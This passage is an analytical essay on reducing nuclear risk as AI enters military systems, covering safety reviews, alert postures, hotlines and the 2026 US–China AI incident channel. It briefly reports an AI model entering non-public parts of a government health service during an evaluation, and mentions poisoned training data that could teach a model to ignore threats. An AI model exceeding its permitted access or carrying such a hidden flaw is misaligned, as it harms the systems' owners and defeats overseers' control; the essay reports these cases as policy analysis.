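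The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold safety reviews that account for AI. It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Commercial companies develop most advanced AI, but their engineers seldom understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand the AI. The Initiative therefore wants governments to find out where AI is used and what new weaknesses it creates, including in intelligence, hacking, targeting and decision support.

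Reviewers would need a list of every model that can affect a nuclear decision, with its version, supplier and training data. They would also have to record who sees each model's output and what those people can check it against. The list would have to include models outside the nuclear command. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 came from a chatbot at Special Operations Command, and a review of missile warning would not have examined that chatbot.

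One objection is that reviews go out of date, because a supplier can replace an AI model in an afternoon, whereas a warhead may stay much the same for decades. Governments could require a smaller review before each major update, though this would delay urgent corrections as well as risky changes. Officials may also ignore or soften the findings. In 1979 the Pentagon told President Carter that it had eliminated a kind of error that happened again four months later. The results would mostly be secret, so a review would do little to reassure rivals. Still, reviews are easier to adopt than a treaty because a country becomes safer by fixing its own faults, whatever its rivals do.

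### Always and never

Any lock or check that reviewers recommend to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch can also block a genuine order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire by mistake. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros until 1977 so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

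Suppose that a system of checks decides whether a warning is real. Each check accepts 1 per cent of false warnings and rejects 5 per cent of real ones, and the checks err independently:

| Rule for accepting a warning | False warnings accepted | Real warnings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three checks | 3% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

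The numbers are invented. Requiring all three checks to agree nearly eliminates false warnings but rejects one real warning in seven. Requiring two of three lets through fewer false warnings and rejects fewer real ones than a single check, so good design can make the dilemma much less severe. But this works only if the checks are independent.

**Independent sensors and models.** AI could provide one of the checks. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with earlier ones, or look for patterns that indicate a broken sensor. These programs would need different data than the model that raises the alarm uses. Such data is expensive, and truly different data on missile launches may not exist. Resolving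 disagreements between models also takes time, and officers with six minutes left might follow the majority.

Armed forces could use staged delays, letting software take easily reversible steps at once but requiring a wait before steps that a rival could see as hostile. But an enemy who learned of a ten-minute wait could plan an attack that took eight minutes. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak would have to identify dangerous actions, and even an ordinary precaution can alarm a rival, as state A's bomber movements did in the opening example.

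The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require that people can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Switching a system off is useful only if people can still do its work. A headquarters used to 200 AI-assisted reports a day may no longer have the staff to write ten without AI. An attacker might also make a system misbehave so that its owners switch it off just before the real attack. Regular practice without AI would help with both problems. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

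**Testing under attack.** Testers can imitate an attacker by sending false signals, breaking into networks or corrupting training data. Mennesson and Harjani warn that corrupted data could teach a model to ignore specific threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. If only one input in a million triggers such a flaw, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers who know what attackers look for will do better, but they can try only the attacks they think of, and a rival keeps its best ones secret. The tests also need a separate copy of the system, because test data on a live system set off the false alarm of November 1979. The copy has to match the real system closely, including its latest updates.

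### More time through changes in alert posture

These measures all add checks to a short decision period. A government can instead lengthen that period by planning to fire later. Under launch on warning, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If a country plans to retaliate only after warheads have landed, a false alarm usually becomes clear when nothing explodes, as happened in 1962 after a report of a missile heading for Tampa. The country then has less need for very fast AI, and officers have time to question the output of the AI they use.

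The Arms Control Association calls for steps away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. States could also store warheads apart from their missiles, as China long did with most of its arsenal, so that nobody could launch the warheads within minutes.

| Posture | Time to decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Minutes | A launch in response to a false alarm |
| Retaliation only after impact | Hours or more | Missiles, leaders or communications may not survive |
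| Warheads stored apart | Hours to days | A race to put them back in a crisis |

The United States would keep its second-strike capability if it waited, because its submarines at sea would survive and could still destroy any attacker's cities. The usual objection to waiting is that an attack could destroy the roughly 400 American missiles in silos before launch. It is harder to ensure that someone survives to give the order and that the submarines receive it, so better-protected communications and clear rules of succession would make waiting safer. Countries with few or no submarines have more reason to fear waiting, and more countries could share that fear if AI makes mobile launchers easier to find.

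A change of plan is also invisible from outside, so Moscow could not easily confirm that Washington had given up launch on warning. Inspectors could confirm that warheads were in storage, but storage creates a new danger in a crisis. If one side began to put its warheads back on its missiles as a precaution, the other might take this as preparation for a first strike and do the same. Each would then have a reason to finish first, and perhaps to attack before its rival was ready. Storing warheads separately works best when both sides can do without the affected missiles because their submarines already protect them. Each government then has little reason to hurry and can leave its warheads in storage while it asks what the other is doing.

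## Hotlines, launch notices and the US–China channel for AI incidents

A government that waits before it reacts can use the time to ask its rival what happened. The answer helps only if it is believable, comes quickly and reaches the people monitoring the systems. Governments try to make this possible through confidence-building measures, such as notices, hotlines and codes of conduct, which make one state's behaviour easier for another to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the main types during the Cold War.

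### What Washington and Moscow agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The Soviet ambassador sent his coded reports home through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages instead of speech, so each side could translate carefully and think before replying. Operators test it every hour, often with passages from literature, which neither side would mistake for a warning of attack.

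Three more agreements followed over the next twenty-five years:

| Agreement | What each side must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader | Any duty to send a message or to answer one |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Report at once an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and unidentified objects or interference on its warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war | Events that the side concerned does not consider that serious |
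| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Keep ships clear of each other, avoid mock attacks, signal intentions and meet every year | Submerged submarines, and any fixed minimum distance |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the date, launch area and impact area | Shorter-range missiles, and research rockets |

The hotline's first serious use was in the Middle East war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken the aircraft for an American strike on Egypt, so President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing in Syria,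 and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The message about the aircraft reached Moscow before anyone there had to guess their purpose, though nobody knows what Soviet commanders would have done without it.

Under the 1971 agreement, each side judges for itself whether an event could lead to nuclear war and so must be reported. This left room for the false alarms at NORAD to go unreported. In November 1979, American officials thought they had dealt with the alarm within minutes, and Brezhnev's protest four days later suggests that Moscow had not heard about it from them. A government that believes it has an embarrassing error under control has little reason to report it, even though its rival may have seen aircraft take off in response.

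Of these measures, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best evidence of success. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in 1985 that serious incidents had become much less common after the agreement. Relations between the two countries also improved in 1972, which could explain part of the drop. But the agreement kept working in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible, so it probably deserves some of the credit. Naval officers ran it themselves and reviewed each year's incidents at an annual meeting, largely out of public view. The agreement could not restrain captains who had orders to collide, as when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea in 1988.

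Launch notices have become routine. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile's range was too short for the 1988 agreement to apply, but Russia warned the United States through the same channel, about thirty minutes before the launch according to the Kremlin. American officials confirmed that they had received a warning. Their satellites would have detected the missile in flight, but because of the warning they already knew roughly what it was.

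### Two explanations that came too late

On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian and American team launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and to them the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was harder to dismiss than the warning Petrov received in 1983, because one nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. The alarm went up the chain of command, but the rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that the alarm was as serious as he made it sound.

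Norway sent the letter as it was supposed to, but the warning did not get from the Russian government office that received it to the radar station. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. Working together, they could have checked an odd track in minutes. The centre never opened, partly because the governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents.

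Software could close this kind of gap by checking each new track against a list of notified launches and showing any match next to the radar picture. It should never cancel an alarm because of a match, though, since an attacker could announce a research flight and fire a missile at the scheduled time.

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan, so there was no advance notice. The missile crashed near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's armed forces made the flight public the next day, and India acknowledged it on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction". Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armies' heads of operations to explain. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something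 about the flight seemed wrong.

India and Pakistan had agreed years earlier to announce ballistic missile tests and to report nuclear weapons accidents, but neither agreement covered a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures, so its first explanation was at best incomplete.

A state that has just fired a missile by mistake may need days to find out why, and its officials will be reluctant to say anything until they know. Finding the cause could take much longer with a machine-learning system, since engineers may have to rerun the model many times to understand what it did. But some useful facts are available almost at once. India could have told Pakistan within minutes that nobody had ordered the launch, that the missile was unarmed and that no other forces were moving. Under an agreement on accidents,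 the first message should therefore contain only such facts, and the cause should be left for later.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Straight after the shootdown, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

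This was a political choice rather than an equipment failure. Beijing treats military contact partly as a reward for good relations and withdraws it to show anger. It suspended several channels in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only when Xi met Biden in San Francisco in November 2023, as the South China Morning Post reported. Chinese officials have also long objected that safety arrangements make it less risky for American forces to operate near China's coast. In their view, guaranteeing an answer would reward Washington for behaviour that Beijing wants to stop.

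There is some logic in this, but it closes the lines when people most need them. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline open through far worse disputes, perhaps partly because they had come close to nuclear war before they built it. The United States and China have had no crisis of that severity since both acquired nuclear weapons. They also have no equivalent of the 1988 agreement, though China did give some advance notice in September 2024 when it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific.

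Even so, some arrangements between the two countries have lasted. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both governments benefit. They propose a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents built the same way. Beijing cut off the maritime talks, along with other channels, in 2022, so regular meetings make a dialogue more likely to last but do not guarantee it.

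### The agreement of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and the Chinese wording appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
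| Talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

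President Donald Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This is probably just a difference over names, but it could matter if a modest program, such as one that sorts radar tracks, fails and an official has to decide whether the failure falls under a channel for "super intelligence".

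Neither text defines an AI incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, described a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. As he described it, each side would report its own faults, as under the 1971 agreement, and would decide for itself which ones are serious.

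A case from June 2026 shows what the channel might have to handle. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that anyone's records had been accessed. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from an American company and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. The US government could have explained the intrusion only if OpenAI had noticed and reported it. A channel between governments therefore also needs rules for how quickly companies report to their own government.

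EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. An economic ministry would probably run it. China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side of an earlier round of AI talks. Trade officials meet often and have a lot to offer each other, which might keep the channel in use. But they do not run warning centres at night, and an alert left in a trade ministry until morning would repeat the Russian failure of 1995.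 A tariff dispute could also halt talks that are tied to trade.

It is unclear whether the US–China exchange on AI promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later neither government had announced a date for the exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), although in September he had been reluctant to add any. By early December there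 was no public account of a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

Neither September text mentions military systems. After Shenzhen, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is one official's description and doesn't define "major". It also concerns who decides rather than what either side must report. If a software fault sent a drone across a line, that would hardly count as a major operation, and neither side would have to report it.

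The military memorandum might cover such a drone, but it was not finished when the leaders met. Officers from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine Profil, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. Nothing made public about the memorandum mentions AI. After an accident with a military AI system, the economic officials who run the AI channel and the officers who run the crisis channel might therefore each expect the other group to call.

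Russia is outside both arrangements. On the day Trump and Xi met, they and Putin promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue.

The September agreement is still worth having. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, and an unfinished channel gives officials a reason to meet. Drills would be the quickest way to improve the channel. Each side could send a mock alert at an inconvenient hour and record how long it took to reach someone with authority over armed forces. The two sides could also agree on a short list of events that always require a message, even when the sender thinks everything is under control. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic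 Scientists that without shared criteria for a notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

### An agreement for autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give armed forces a forum to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy, and it could build on existing maritime talks between the United States and China. An earlier article in China-US Focus suggested setting up a hotline for AI incidents and adding defence departments to the civilian talks on AI.

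The naval agreement suits this purpose partly because it regulates what ships visibly do, so it does not depend on knowing what a captain intends. A rule that no drone may fly an attack pattern against a rival's ship would work whether a pilot or a program controlled the drone. The other side could see a violation even though it cannot tell from outside how much autonomy the drone has. The agreement's annual meetings would also be useful after a near-collision, because each side could bring its own video and tracks, and an engineer could explain a fault without handing over any code.

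Other parts of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would be harder to copy. The US and Soviet navies could not agree on a minimum distance, so they left captains to keep "well clear" and trusted their seamanship. A program needs a specific distance or a set of examples. A rival can exploit a published distance. If every patrol drone had to turn away when another craft came within 500 metres, a few cheap boats could drive the drones out of a disputed strait without firing a shot. Commanders who foresaw this would resist the rule or quietly program exceptions.

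The naval agreement also drew on many years of collisions and complaints, which had shown officers which manoeuvres caused trouble. Rival autonomous systems have met far less often, so a sensible agreement might begin with only a few rules, such as signals that mark an uncrewed craft as malfunctioning, and add more each year in response to incidents.

Brookings distinguishes between mechanisms that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely and those that limit the harm if one happens. Rules of conduct mainly help prevent a crisis, while a hotline is mostly useful after something has gone wrong, when ordinary networks may also have failed. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, aims to let leaders keep talking in those conditions. Existing hotlines mostly join two capitals and rely on a few satellites and cables. CATALINK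 would connect many governments, using simple devices and several independent ways to pass on a message. Its designers favour openly published designs, so that each country can check that nobody has hidden a weakness in the equipment. But the project is still a plan that no group of nuclear powers has adopted, and better equipment would not help when a government chooses not to answer, as China did when Austin called.

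### Lies and silence

A rival can also use a channel to lie. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter publicly called this false, since the Soviet operation had killed the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them.

How far to trust a message depends on how likely the rival would be to send the same one during a real attack. Suppose that a drone has hit a radar and the victim thinks attack and accident equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of attack once a message arrives is the share of attacks that produce such a message, divided by the sum of that share and the share of accidents that produce it. The last column applies the same rule to silence:

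| Message | Sent after an accident | Sent after an attack | Chance of attack if it arrives | Chance of attack if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 95% | 90% | 49% | 67% |
| Prompt explanation with details the victim can check | 90% | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| Explanation plus a costly step, such as grounding all nearby drones | 80% | 5% | 6% | 83% |

After an AI incident, a bare denial of hostile intent is nearly worthless, because an attacker would send it as readily as an innocent state. A denial is more useful when it comes with a step that an attacker would be reluctant to take. For example, a state that grounds its drones is probably telling the truth, because grounding them would spoil a real attack. An incident agreement could list such steps in advance so that officials would not have to devise them during a crisis.

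The last column shows a danger that supporters of hotlines seldom mention. Once both sides expect prompt explanations, silence looks like a sign of guilt. If the failure that misdirected the drone has also cut the line, or if an official is afraid to send anything without permission, the victim may become more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. This is a good reason to have backup routes and hourly tests, which would at least help each side tell a broken line from a rival who has chosen not to answer.

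### Too slow for machines

A hotline cannot stop a flash war while it is under way. If a duty officer needs five minutes to write, approve and send a message, software that responds to a rival's drones once a second will have responded 300 times before the message arrives.

Automatic messages could narrow the gap. The Kremlin described its warning before the Dnipro strike as automatic, and a drone that lost contact with its operators could likewise broadcast a fault signal within a second. An attacker could imitate the signal, so a rival's software should not lower its defences on receiving one. But the software could safely delay a wider response for a few minutes while people talked.

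However, most of the dangerous steps in earlier crises took much longer than a second. Soviet units in 1983 stayed on alert for days, and a government deciding whether to avenge a wrecked radar would probably take hours. A slow channel is fast enough for those decisions. It may also help the sender find its own mistake. In the opening example, A moved its bombers because its software had reported jamming. If A's officers had sent B an honest message, they would have accused B of jamming their radars. B would have denied it, and the denial alone would have proved little. But if B had also shown that its jammers were switched off, someone in A might have looked for another cause and found the contractor's update.
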